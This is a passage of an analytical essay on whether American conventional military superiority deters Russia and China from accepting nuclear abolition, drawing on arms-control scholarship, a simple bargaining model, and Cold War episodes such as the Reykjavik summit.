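# Conventional military superiority as an obstacle to Russian and Chinese acceptance of nuclear abolition

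## Nuclear zero and the military forces involved

A state with weaker conventional (non-nuclear) forces has reason to resist nuclear abolition, because it would lose the weapon that offsets this weakness. This problem applies mainly to Russia and China. The United States is better able than either to strike accurately at long range and to fight far from home, and their nuclear weapons are a large part of what makes an American attack on them too dangerous to consider.

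Nuclear zero, or abolition, means the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons by all states. Nine countries held roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists has since updated. Abolition would have to include the 90 or so warheads of Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge having any, and about 2,360 retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. It would also need a rule about warhead components, because the United States stores some 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads at a single plant in Texas.

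Analysts use the term "low numbers" for a stage well before zero, when arsenals contain tens or a few hundred warheads. Britain is already at this stage, with about 225. To reach the British level, the United States or Russia would have to scrap about 94 or 95 percent of the warheads now in its military stockpile.

### The commitment to disarm

Article VI of the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) obliges every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament" under strict international supervision. This would cover tanks, bombers and warships as well as warheads, and states would keep roughly the forces they need to maintain order at home.

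A conventionally weaker state can argue from Article VI's clause on general and complete disarmament that nuclear weapons should be eliminated only when large conventional forces are too. The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives this argument stronger support, because it places the elimination of nuclear weapons "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. But Article VI itself lists the two kinds of disarmament side by side and does not make either wait for the other, so a government that cites the preamble as a reason to keep its warheads is adding a condition that the operative text lacks. The law is not settled, and *The Meaning of Article VI*, a study of the article under the rules of treaty interpretation, calls the exact scope of the obligations uncertain.

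The duty is also weaker than people often suppose. It is a duty to negotiate, with no date for finishing, and it does not bind India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty. The parties meet every five years or so to review progress, and their 2026 conference closed on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) records. (SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes standard data on arms and military budgets.)

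Nuclear abolition returned to mainstream politics when two former secretaries of state, a former defence secretary and a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed it in *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). They urged Washington to revive the aim that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had discussed at their Reykjavik summit, and named eight steps towards it. Perry was among the advisers who later won over Barack Obama, then a presidential candidate, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear weapons free world*. In Prague on 5 April 2009, Obama committed the United States to seek a world without nuclear weapons, though "perhaps not in my lifetime", and promised to keep an effective arsenal as long as such weapons exist (*Remarks of President Barack Obama*, 2009).

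The eight steps proposed in 2007 include longer warning times, deeper nuclear cuts, a ban on nuclear tests, control of uranium enrichment and the settling of regional conflicts, but none deals with conventional forces. Dennis Gormley, an American specialist in missiles and precision weapons, noted this gap in *The Path to Deep Nuclear Reductions* (2009). He wrote that experts had thought hard about verification and enforcement, but much less about why Russia would want a world that American conventional forces would dominate.

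### The forces on the conventional side

Conventional superiority is an advantage in non-nuclear military power. It includes weapons and the sensors, networks and bases that make them effective. In the 2001 American campaign in Afghanistan, for example, the commander ran the battle from a headquarters in Tampa, Florida, with constant links to forward headquarters in Kuwait and Uzbekistan. Satellites carried near-live drone video to command centres. A country with the same aircraft but without the satellites or the use of Uzbek territory could not have fought the war that way.

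Precision strike is non-nuclear attack with guided weapons accurate enough to destroy a chosen target, often at long range. A typical weapon is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a fairly cheap kit that bolts on to an ordinary 2,000-pound bomb and uses GPS signals to steer it to a set of coordinates. Although the kit looks simple, Gormley points out that it took about six years of research, development and testing.

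A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons or the system that commands them, rather than its cities. India's May 2025 strikes on Pakistani air and missile bases were close to a conventional example, since SIPRI judges that the bases probably have nuclear-related roles. The strikes show that non-nuclear weapons can reach such sites in a war between two nuclear powers, but SIPRI does not claim that India was trying to destroy warheads, and both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

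A state's survivable force consists of the nuclear weapons it could still use to retaliate after an enemy's counterforce first strike. The standard example is a missile submarine on patrol, because an attacker has to find it first. A British missile submarine carries about 40 warheads. The survivable force matters more for deterrence than the total size of the arsenal, since even a large stock of warheads deters very little if an enemy could destroy them in their bunkers.

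Finally, missile defence systems detect and intercept missiles in flight. The largest current project is Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned shield for the United States, for which SIPRI gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion. Even a defence that could not stop a full attack could worry an opponent, because if precision strikes had already destroyed most of the opponent's missiles, the interceptors would face only the few that survived. Gormley therefore considers the combination of conventional counterforce and missile defence, even imperfect missile defence, one of the chief obstacles to deep nuclear cuts, let alone abolition.

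### Arsenals and military budgets

*World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), gives the most recent comparable warhead figures. It separates deployed warheads, which sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces, from the larger military stockpile of all warheads available for use. The total inventory also includes retired warheads that are still intact. The table lists the chapter's warhead estimates for January 2026 beside military spending for 2025 from SIPRI's annual fact sheet (SIPRI, 2026).

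| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Military spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | $954 billion |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | $190 billion (estimate) |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | $336 billion (estimate) |

The warhead numbers in the table are uncertain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above the table's figure. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired in February, ending a source of official data. China publishes no figure. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos. They also think that China stores nearly all its warheads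 separately from their launchers, though its arsenal is growing faster than any other.

Even so, the idea of an "offset" fits Russia's figures in the table closely. Russia spends about a fifth of what the United States spends on its military but has the larger nuclear stockpile, which gives it an equality with Washington that it could not afford in aircraft carriers or satellites. The idea fits China less well. China spends a little over a third as much as the United States but has only a sixth as many usable warheads. If those warheads offset American conventional power, they do so because some might survive an attack and reach their targets, not because they match the American total.

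Military spending gives a single figure for each country, but it is a poor guide to who would win a particular war, partly because of how it is counted. SIPRI converts budgets into dollars at current exchange rates, and a dollar's worth of roubles or yuan generally buys more soldiers and locally made equipment than a dollar does in the United States. The Russian and Chinese figures are also estimates, and about 79 per cent of Russia's national defence budget was secret in 2025. Military aid counts as the donor's spending. American expenditure fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, largely because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine. That fall does not indicate a loss of American strength, because the United States kept investing in its own nuclear and advanced conventional weapons that year. Congress has since approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to Asia Pacific Defence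 Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*.

The totals also include spending on nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to use them to estimate the military balance after abolition. In 2025 the United States set aside $9.9 billion for its new class of nuclear-armed submarines alone.

A more basic problem is that annual military budgets do not show what forces a state could use in a particular war. They do not measure the ships and missiles it has accumulated over decades, or how much of its force it could bring to one place. The United States spreads its forces over several regions, whereas a war over Taiwan would take place close to China. Allies could add to American strength. The 32 members of NATO together spent $1,581 billion in 2025, more than eight times as much as Russia, but how much of that would count in any given war depends on which members chose to fight.

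One war cannot establish a general rule, but the war in Ukraine shows that relative military spending does not reliably predict the outcome. Russia outspent Ukraine by more than two to one in 2025, an estimated $190 billion to $84.1 billion, yet nearly four years after the full-scale invasion the two were fighting a war of attrition. Part of the explanation is that Ukraine also fought with aid counted in other countries' spending. Another part is what the money bought. Russia has shifted towards large numbers of cheap weapons, especially drones, which have partly made up for its losses of more expensive aircraft and armoured vehicles.

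### Guided weapons in the 1991 Gulf War

What American forces can do with particular weapons alarms a weaker power more than the size of the American budget does. The campaign of early 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, showed what those weapons could do. Most of the bombs dropped were unguided, but guided bombs made a very large difference where the coalition used them. Drawing on the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, a 1993 US government study, Gormley reports that an aircraft with guided bombs could attack two targets in one flight, whereas aircraft with unguided bombs needed six flights to attack one target.

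Guided bombs therefore reduce the number of flights needed twelvefold. To attack 60 targets, a commander would need 30 flights with guided bombs and 360 without them. Fewer flights put fewer aircraft at risk. The attacker could also hit all the targets in much less time, which may matter more to an opponent with a limited number of vital sites.

The figures have limits because they count targets attacked, not targets destroyed, and come from a war against an opponent with little ability to observe the battlefield. The coalition had satellite intelligence, GPS positions and airborne radar that picked out moving vehicles. Iraq had nothing comparable, and within minutes of the war's start precision strikes were hitting the command system through which it might have organised a response. Yet virtually all the coalition's weapons were decades old, and Gormley finds no dramatic innovation in doctrine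 or organisation. Soviet military theorists had noticed American guided munitions in the 1970s and expected them to bring about what they called a "military-technological revolution".

In later wars, American forces gained capabilities they had lacked in 1991, above all speed. Over Kosovo in 1999, NATO aircraft took off with fixed target coordinates, so a target that moved during the flight was likely to escape. In Afghanistan two years later, American controllers on the ground used off-the-shelf GPS receivers and laser binoculars to send fresh coordinates to aircraft circling at 35,000 feet. The time between finding a target and attacking it fell from hours to minutes. By 2009 Gormley thought it conceivable that a fighter with eight guided bombs could hit eight targets in one flight, and that a B-2 stealth bomber could hit as many as 216.

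He thought these methods worked best against regional states such as Iran or North Korea. American performance suffered once the Taliban and al-Qaeda scattered and turned to more fleeting kinds of fighting. Russia and China were "quite another matter", partly because their modern air defences would be much harder to get through and partly because attacking either could end in nuclear war. Abolition would leave the air defences in place and remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

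## Why abolition would favour the conventionally stronger state

The argument that Moscow and Beijing reject abolition because of American conventional superiority has four steps:

1. Nuclear weapons make it very costly to attack the state that owns them, even if its other forces are weak.
2. Abolition removes this cost.
3. A conventionally stronger state can then threaten war more believably, and so demand more in a dispute.
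4. The weaker state foresees these demands and refuses to give up its nuclear weapons.

Abolition could favour the stronger state even if it never started a war. If both sides can see that it would win one with losses it could bear, a threat may be enough to change the terms of a dispute over territory or alliances.

### The equaliser argument

Harold Brown, US defence secretary under Jimmy Carter, thought that America's ability to project power, and "the concern that it may be used to intimidate, attack, or overthrow regimes", made nuclear weapons more attractive as a way to offset that power (cited in Perkovich and Acton, *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, 2009).

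Brown opposed abolition. In *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy* (2007), he and John Deutch, a former director of central intelligence, attacked the appeal that Shultz, Perry and colleagues had made that year. They argued that even if the United States gave up its overwhelming nuclear superiority, its conventional predominance would still give "aspiring states" a strong motive to seek the bomb. Their argument concerns countries that want a first weapon, so applying it to Russia and China, which have had nuclear weapons for decades, requires a further inference.

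Perkovich and Acton support disarmament and wanted to find out what would make it safe. They expect that Russia and China would want to be sure, early in any reductions, that abolition would not increase America's relative power. Both countries, they write, would feel they had to keep nuclear weapons unless Washington showed it was willing to stop intervening alone or with a few partners.

Futter and Zala (2013), in *A Sustainable Approach to Nuclear Zero*, used this argument to criticise the Obama administration's plan to cut its nuclear weapons and rely more on conventional ones. The greater reliance on conventional weapons was meant partly to calm critics at home who feared that nuclear cuts would weaken the country. The administration was developing missile defences and Prompt Global Strike, a programme for hitting a target anywhere in the world with a conventional warhead in as little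 as an hour. Its 2010 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the official statement of American nuclear policy, gave "unrivaled U.S. conventional military capabilities" as one reason why a smaller nuclear force would be enough.

Futter and Zala object that this substitution helps only the United States. Better conventional weapons let it manage with fewer nuclear ones, but they also make a world without nuclear weapons more dangerous for its rivals, who then have more reason to keep theirs. In their longer article, *Advanced US conventional weapons and nuclear disarmament* (2013), they predict that Washington will be "the sole traveler" on this route to abolition. *Forging a Path to a Post-Nuclear U.S. Military*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, had already urged the Clinton administration to let precise conventional weapons take over much of the role of nuclear weapons.

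Futter and Zala make an argument about incentives. They do not show that Moscow or Beijing would have accepted abolition if Washington had cancelled both programmes. They concede that technical obstacles and tight budgets hindered the most ambitious versions, but argue that Russian and Chinese leaders care less about what Washington funds in a given year than about how vulnerable their countries might be later.

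### A simple bargaining model

A small model helps to show what the argument assumes. Two states dispute something worth V to each of them, and each holds half of it. If the stronger state goes to war, it can expect a payoff of

pV − c − qN

where p is its chance of winning, c is what the war costs it, q is the chance that its opponent uses nuclear weapons, and N is the damage they would do. The stronger state can believably threaten war only if this payoff is larger than the share it already has.

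Using invented numbers, let V = 100, so that the stronger state now holds 50. Let p = 0.8, c = 15, q = 0.05 and N = 1,000.

| | Expected winnings (pV) | War costs (c) | Expected nuclear damage (qN) | Payoff from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear weapons | 80 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| After abolition | 80 | 15 | 0 | 65 |
| After abolition, with p at 0.65 | 65 | 15 | 0 | 50 |

With nuclear weapons in place, war is worth 15 to the stronger state, much less than the 50 it already holds, so a threat to fight would be a bluff. After abolition, war is worth 65. The stronger state would then rather fight than settle for 50, and the weaker state would have to give up at least another 15 to keep the peace.

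The weaker state might have to hand over more. If its war costs are also 15, fighting would leave it with 20 − 15 = 5, so it would do better to concede up to 95 to the stronger state. Its loss from abolition could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 45, depending on how much the stronger state demanded.

The demand disappears if p falls to 0.65, because war is then worth exactly 50. So a state can be likely to win a war and still gain no bargaining power from abolition. The same happens if p stays at 0.8 but the cost of fighting doubles to 30, which a weaker state might achieve with good air defences and a large army. Both p and c vary from war to war, and the American chance of winning might be much lower near the Chinese coast than elsewhere.

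But a state that gives up its nuclear weapons has to guess what p will be for decades, which is why Futter and Zala's point about uncertainty matters. Suppose the weaker state thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. If p is 0.5, neither side can profit from war and the weaker state neither gains nor loses, but if p is 0.8, it loses at least 15. Its expected loss is therefore at least 7.5, even though the stronger state would demand nothing if p were 0.65, the average of the two.

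The model leaves out allies and assumes that both sides agree about p. It also measures all outcomes on one scale, which may be its least realistic feature. Brown was talking about the overthrow of regimes, and a government that fears being overthrown may not be willing to trade its survival for anything else.

### The value of ending the nuclear risk

The example has so far included only what the weaker state would lose from abolition. Abolition would also free that state from the danger of nuclear war, which could begin through an accident or a false alarm as well as a deliberate attack. Suppose that such a war would do the weaker state damage of 1,000. If its leaders put the chance of one at 1 per cent, ending the risk is worth 10 to them, which is less than the 15 they would have to concede, so they refuse abolition. If they put the chance at 2 per cent, ending the risk is worth 20 and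 they accept.

(This is the chance of nuclear war from any cause while the arsenals remain. It is a different quantity from q, the chance of nuclear use once the stronger state has attacked.)

The weaker state would accept abolition only if it put the risk of nuclear war above 1.5 per cent, or above 4.5 per cent if the stronger state can extract the full 45. Nobody can estimate that risk so precisely. Two governments could agree about both sides' forces and still disagree about abolition because one thought nuclear war slightly more likely. The decision also depends on the period they consider. An annual risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 1 per cent over ten years and 2 per cent over twenty, so a leader facing a one-off loss of 15 would refuse abolition when looking ten years ahead but accept it when looking twenty years ahead.

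Psychology probably makes nuclear-armed states more likely to refuse abolition. Perkovich and Acton note that people value a thing more when they already have it. Their example is Tony Blair, who announced in 2006 that Britain would replace its nuclear-armed submarines and told Parliament that it would be irresponsible to risk giving up "one of the mainstays of our security since the war". In the model, a government that gave double weight to every point it lost would keep its weapons unless it estimated the risk of nuclear war at more than 3 per cent.

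There is some historical evidence about the risk, though it is hard to turn into a percentage. The former American diplomat Steven Pifer, in *A Realist's Rationale for a World without Nuclear Weapons*, describes a series of close calls, several of them on the Soviet or Russian side:

- During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev allowed his commander in Cuba to use short-range nuclear weapons against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow. Washington did not know that these weapons were on the island, and many of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade.
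- In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, ignored the protocol for alerting his superiors to an attack and reported a malfunction.
- In January 1995 the Russian warning system mistook a research rocket from Norway for an American submarine missile, and the alert reportedly reached President Boris Yeltsin.

Pifer attributes the good outcomes to luck. FAS's *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* argues similarly that past luck does not make the danger less real. It calls Russia's arsenal the only threat to America's existence and adds that Russians can say the same about America's arsenal. A Russian leader who took this view could accept considerable conventional inferiority in return for abolition.

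Analysts disagree about whether nuclear deterrence can keep preventing war between great powers. *What's Next?*, Perkovich and Acton's 2009 reply to critics of their study, presents the American Frank Miller as the defender of deterrence. He writes that nuclear weapons discourage great powers from using force against each other. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais adds that nuclear-armed states see deterrence as a safer way than disarmament to avoid a major conventional war. The British strategist Lawrence Freedman finds it hard to believe that sixty years of restraint can continue for another sixty. The close calls do not settle this disagreement, because Petrov's decision in 1983 can count as evidence either that the system nearly failed or that it had enough human judgement in it to work.

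Writing soon after Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine, Pifer thought the chance of an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States was almost infinitesimal, and saw more danger in places such as North Korea and South Asia. If Russian leaders agreed with him, they would expect to gain very little from ending the risk of nuclear war with the United States, and their conventional weakness would weigh more heavily in their decision on abolition.

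### Why low numbers are different from zero

Perkovich and Acton accept that the conventional imbalance is an obstacle to abolition, but they deny that it justifies a Chinese build-up or an American or Russian refusal to make deep cuts to low numbers. A state with a hundred survivable warheads that can threaten its rivals' capitals and leaders can still make an attack ruinous for the attacker. As long as each power has such weapons, they argue, conventional inferiority need be no harder to bear than it has been in the past.

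The invented numbers give the same result. Nuclear weapons deter the stronger state as long as the expected damage, qN, is more than 15. If deep reductions cut N from 1,000 to 400, the expected damage is 20 and war yields 45, so the stronger state is still better off keeping its 50. The expected damage falls to zero only when N is zero.

This reasoning fails if the smaller force cannot survive an attack. If precision strikes and missile defences could stop so many of the remaining weapons that q fell to 0.01, the expected damage would be only 4 and the payoff from war would be 61. Perkovich and Acton reject the conventional imbalance as an excuse for large arsenals only on the condition that the major powers first deal with missile defence. Futter and Zala are more pessimistic, and warn that reductions could stall early because Chinese strategists see American strike weapons and missile defences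 together as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. They therefore disagree mainly about whether small arsenals would survive, and much less about conventional power in general.

In 2009 there had been little study of whether small arsenals make nuclear use more likely. Perkovich and Acton complained that analysts who feared nuclear use at low numbers had not modelled their assumptions or tested them in international discussion. Freedman granted that small numbers increase the effect of a first strike, but saw no reason to expect danger merely because arsenals had fallen below some threshold. Governments may also resist low numbers for reasons unrelated to conventional forces. Some American strategists, for example, worried that if the United States cut its arsenal to a few hundred warheads, China would race to match it.

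Brown and Deutch thought that conventional superiority allowed the United States to cut its arsenal well below the 8,000 or more warheads it then had, but they rejected abolition even as an aspiration.

### Whether the stronger state would use its advantage

A state that could demand more after abolition might choose not to, but Americans who favour abolition have often cited their country's conventional superiority as a reason for it. The American Interest's *Ban the Bomb Really* (2008) argues that it makes particularly good sense for the United States to lead the campaign, because its conventional superiority has made nuclear weapons less politically useful to it than ever before.

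Pifer thinks that if states could verify the elimination of all nuclear weapons, geography, allies and the world's strongest conventional forces would leave the United States very secure. It could still deter attacks. Ten B-2 bombers, each carrying fifteen 2,000-pound guided bombs, could strike 150 important buildings in an enemy capital, and a single converted missile submarine could fire up to 154 cruise missiles at a city. An enemy's leaders would also have to fear for their own lives.

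Pifer includes bombers among his examples of how to prevent a war, but a Russian planner would notice that they could also be used to start one without fear of a nuclear reply. Pifer accepts that a world without nuclear weapons may look different to Russia, which borders both NATO and a rising China and lags behind the West in advanced conventional weapons.

Perkovich and Acton argue that a case for abolition that convinces one country's public it would be safer may lead other countries to conclude that they would lose relative power. Leah and Lowther (2017), who are critics of abolition, write in *Conventional Arms and Nuclear Peace* that disarmament on its own would make the world safer for American power projection and could benefit the United States disproportionately. They report that Russian and Chinese analysts repeatedly say the same.

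Many American officials are not keen supporters of abolition, even though it seems to offer the United States so much. David Jonas and Patrick Rhoads, writing in The Washington Times (2024), claim both that the United States would not agree to abolition under any conditions they can reasonably foresee and that it would not be the holdout, since it depends less on nuclear weapons than its rivals do. These claims are hard to reconcile, but their reluctance clearly comes from the fear that a country such as Iran could secretly build a few warheads and blackmail everyone else. The bargaining model assumes that nobody cheats. If hidden weapons brought back some of the nuclear danger, abolition would be worth less to the stronger state too.

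American enthusiasm for abolition may also depend on the size of the American lead. *If You Want Peace, Prepare for Nuclear War* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says that neglecting nuclear weapons seemed reasonable just after the Cold War, when the United States had unprecedented power.

American conduct gives weaker states some grounds for concern. Brown and Deutch counted Libya's decision to renounce its nuclear programme among the successes of non-proliferation policy. In 2011 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Libya, as it had at Iraq in two earlier wars. But Libya never had a nuclear weapon to give up, and both countries were much weaker than the United States. These wars are poor evidence of how Washington would treat Russia or China, whose conventional forces alone could inflict very heavy losses in a war.

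Canada and Mexico have no nuclear weapons and border a United States with overwhelming military force, yet Pifer describes both borders as peaceful. Superiority seems most dangerous where there is a serious dispute. Perkovich and Acton name Taiwan and perhaps the Russian periphery among the conflicts that would need a settlement, or at least lasting stability, before the nuclear powers could contemplate abolition. They think the governments involved keep nuclear weapons partly to stop others from settling these disputes by force.

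Even a peaceful record would give a weaker state limited reassurance, because it cannot rely on a stronger state's intentions. A state with missile defences may have no plan to strike first and use its interceptors to stop the retaliation, but, as Perkovich and Acton point out, its rivals cannot be sure of that. Similarly, an American president might sincerely promise not to exploit conventional superiority, but could not guarantee that later presidents would keep the promise.

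Such a promise would be valuable if the weaker state could believe it. Suppose each side puts the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent, so abolition is worth 10 to both. If the stronger state then demands concessions worth 15, it ends up 25 better off and the weaker state 5 worse off. If it limits its demand to 5, it still gains 15 and the weaker state gains 5, so both have reason to agree. But the stronger state would make its promise before abolition and could break it once the weaker state had dismantled the weapons that made breaking it dangerous.

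## What other nuclear-armed states have done in the same position

If conventional weakness explains why Russia and China resist abolition, other nuclear-armed states with weak conventional forces should resist it too, and those with strong ones should find it easier to accept. The Cold War is a useful test because the positions were reversed. The Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe, and the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons to offset it.

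### NATO's option of using nuclear weapons first

From the late 1960s, NATO's strategy of "flexible response" kept the option of using nuclear weapons first if a Soviet attack was breaking through. In *Why We Can't Commit to Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons Within 10 Years*, a memorandum of October 1986, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, explained how this helped an outnumbered defender. An attacker usually breaks through by massing tanks and troops at one point, where they are also an easy nuclear target. Soviet commanders who feared a nuclear strike would have to keep their forces spread out, and NATO could then cope with them using conventional weapons. In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons therefore lowered p, the attacker's chance of winning, as well as adding the expected damage qN, and NATO would have lost both benefits under abolition.

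NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact disagreed about how large the Soviet advantage was. *Conventional Deterrence After Arms Control* (Guertner, 1989) set out the rival figures as the two alliances began the talks that led to the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

| | Soviet figures | NATO figures |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Pact 3.5 million, NATO 3.6 million | Pact 3.1 million, NATO 2.2 million |
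| Tanks | Pact 59,470, NATO 30,699 | Pact 51,500, NATO 16,424 |
| Combat aircraft | NATO ahead 1.5 to 1 in ground-attack aircraft | Pact ahead 2 to 1 |

Much of the disagreement came from counting rules. Soviet officials included light and amphibious tanks, while NATO counted only main battle tanks. They also included naval personnel and left out most construction troops, whereas NATO did the reverse.

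Neither set of figures took account of Soviet weaknesses. Guertner thought the Soviet army needed a quick victory, because in a long war its East European allies might desert it, as Romania had deserted Germany in the Second World War. The army also had to transfer supplies between trains at the Soviet border, where the track became narrower. NATO may therefore have overestimated its chance of losing, but even an exaggerated fear can lead a government to keep its weapons.

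Not everyone in the weaker alliance thought nuclear weapons were a good substitute for troops. Guertner quotes Helmut Schmidt, a former West German chancellor, who had confidence in conventional defence. Schmidt thought it unrealistic to expect West German soldiers to fight on after the first few nuclear explosions on their own soil, and he believed nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring an opponent's nuclear weapons.

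### The Western demand of the 1950s

Western governments had made conventional cuts a condition of nuclear disarmament three decades earlier. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union called for an immediate ban on nuclear weapons and a one-third cut in the great powers' armed forces. Equal percentage cuts would have preserved the Soviet army's proportional lead, and the ban would have removed the nuclear weapons NATO relied on to offset it.

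In June 1954 Britain and France proposed a different order for disarmament to a subcommittee of the UN Disarmament Commission. States would first freeze their forces, then make half of the agreed conventional cuts, and then stop producing nuclear weapons. They would eliminate their nuclear stockpiles only after making the other half of the cuts. The West later softened this to let elimination begin after three-quarters of the conventional cuts.

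On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted much of the Western plan, including the three-quarters rule. It also accepted ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for itself, the United States and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. But in September the United States suspended its support for its own earlier proposals while it reconsidered inspection, which suggests that the conventional imbalance was not the only obstacle. The Soviet Union had conceded in its paper that a state could hide nuclear weapons production from inspectors.

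This episode suggests that distrust of verification can block disarmament even when a rival offers large conventional cuts. It does not isolate the effect of that distrust, though, because Moscow also wanted foreign military bases closed. American forces in Europe depended on those bases, so Washington also had reason to refuse on conventional military grounds.

### The Reykjavik summit

In January 1986, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the plan as propaganda, but President Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, recalled that Reagan's reply accepted the goal but required that the West first have other means of offsetting Soviet conventional forces.

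The two men met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. American officials had expected, at best, agreement on a ceiling of between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads, according to a briefing book in *The Reykjavik File*, a collection of declassified papers (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006). Gorbachev, meanwhile, had been telling his own team that the ultimate aim was to eliminate nuclear weapons.

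He opened by proposing to halve both sides' strategic (long-range) arms and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, according to the *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States, the official documentary history. In return, he wanted both countries to keep to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years and to test space-based defences only in laboratories during that time. This would have restricted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles.

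By the last afternoon, both sides had drafts that halved strategic arms in five years, but they disagreed about the next five. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all remaining strategic arms, including bombers, by the end of 1996. The American draft eliminated only ballistic missiles, so each side could keep up to half of its existing strategic strength in bombers and cruise missiles. Poindexter wrote afterwards that the United States needed these weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in conventional forces, and that Reagan's advisers had recommended rejecting the Soviet wording for this reason.

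Reagan then went much further than his advisers wanted. As the two leaders tried to settle which weapons the drafts covered, he said it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that. George Shultz, the secretary of state, said "Let's do it", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986).

The agreement collapsed over SDI. Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratories" because he feared that the United States would use the ten years of reductions to develop a space-based system that could destroy the Soviet Union's remaining nuclear forces. Reagan answered that by the time anyone could deploy such defences there would be no missiles left to destroy, and that he wanted insurance against some future "madman" who might build nuclear weapons again. He had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and he asked Gorbachev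 to accept his wording as a personal favour. Gorbachev refused, saying it was a matter of principle.

Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev raised conventional forces in the final session at Reykjavik. The immediate obstacle was missile defence, and Reagan, whose side was weaker in conventional forces, had been willing to abolish nuclear weapons in ten years. Reykjavik therefore counts against any claim that conventional weakness always makes a leader refuse abolition.

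Others in the American government did object on those grounds. In a memorandum on 16 October, Poindexter urged Reagan to stop saying in public that he and Gorbachev had discussed abolition within ten years. He argued that without nuclear weapons, peace would again depend on how an aggressor judged the balance of conventional forces, as it had on the eve of the Second World War. The Soviet Union, he argued, could then coerce America's allies without invading them. Poindexter noted on the memorandum that the president had read it and agreed.

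Gorbachev fits the argument better than Reagan, since he proposed abolition while leading the side with the larger army. But he may have had little interest in exploiting that advantage. Guertner describes a Soviet army that had grown from about 3 million men in the mid-1960s to 5.5 million and cost too much for Gorbachev to carry out his economic reforms. He began cutting it unilaterally within a few years of the summit.

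### Thatcher's objections

Poindexter reported that Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Reagan by telephone that without nuclear weapons the Soviets "could just sweep across Europe". She then flew to the United States to see him. Her speaking note, which her adviser Charles Powell (1986) attached to *Camp David*, gave the Soviet advantage as 2 to 1 in tanks, 3 to 1 in artillery and 2 to 1 in tactical aircraft. According to the note, Europeans had no practicable prospect of closing the gap and would be more likely to seek an accommodation with Moscow, often called "Finlandisation" after Finland, which kept its independence by taking care not to offend the Soviet Union. Thatcher wanted Reagan to drop the ten-year goal for ballistic missiles, or at least to make any cuts beyond 50 per cent conditional on redressing the conventional imbalance.

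Thatcher also opposed a ban on ballistic missiles because Britain was buying the American Trident missile for its submarines, and a ban would have made the purchase pointless. The evening before Camp David she told Shultz that the ban would hand the next election to the Labour Party, which favoured giving up Britain's nuclear weapons. She warned that the proposal would "cause you to lose me and the British nation", as Cooper (1986) recorded in *My Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher*. Her speaking note also included the objection that nobody could verify a missile ban. With so many reasons, it is hard to say how much of her opposition came from the conventional balance, and she might well have opposed the plan even if the two sides' conventional forces had been equal.

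In *Press Conference after Camp David talks (nuclear weapons and arms control)*, Thatcher read out a statement she had agreed with Reagan, which gave priority to the 50 per cent cut and did not mention eliminating ballistic missiles. It said that nuclear reductions "would increase the importance of eliminating conventional disparities". But this was not a strict condition for smaller steps. In March 1987 Thatcher told Parliament that NATO was imposing no formal link between conventional forces and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles (Hansard, 1987). Washington and Moscow signed that treaty in December, while the conventional imbalance remained. An alliance with weaker conventional forces could accept losing one class of nuclear weapons as long as it kept others.

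### What the Joint Chiefs thought they would need

After the summit, Reagan ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to plan for the elimination of ballistic missiles by 1996. He told them the plan must not increase the risk to the United States or planned spending. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Joint Chiefs, Key Agencies to Study Plan* reported that critics had complained that he offered to eliminate the missiles without first asking the Chiefs to examine the idea.

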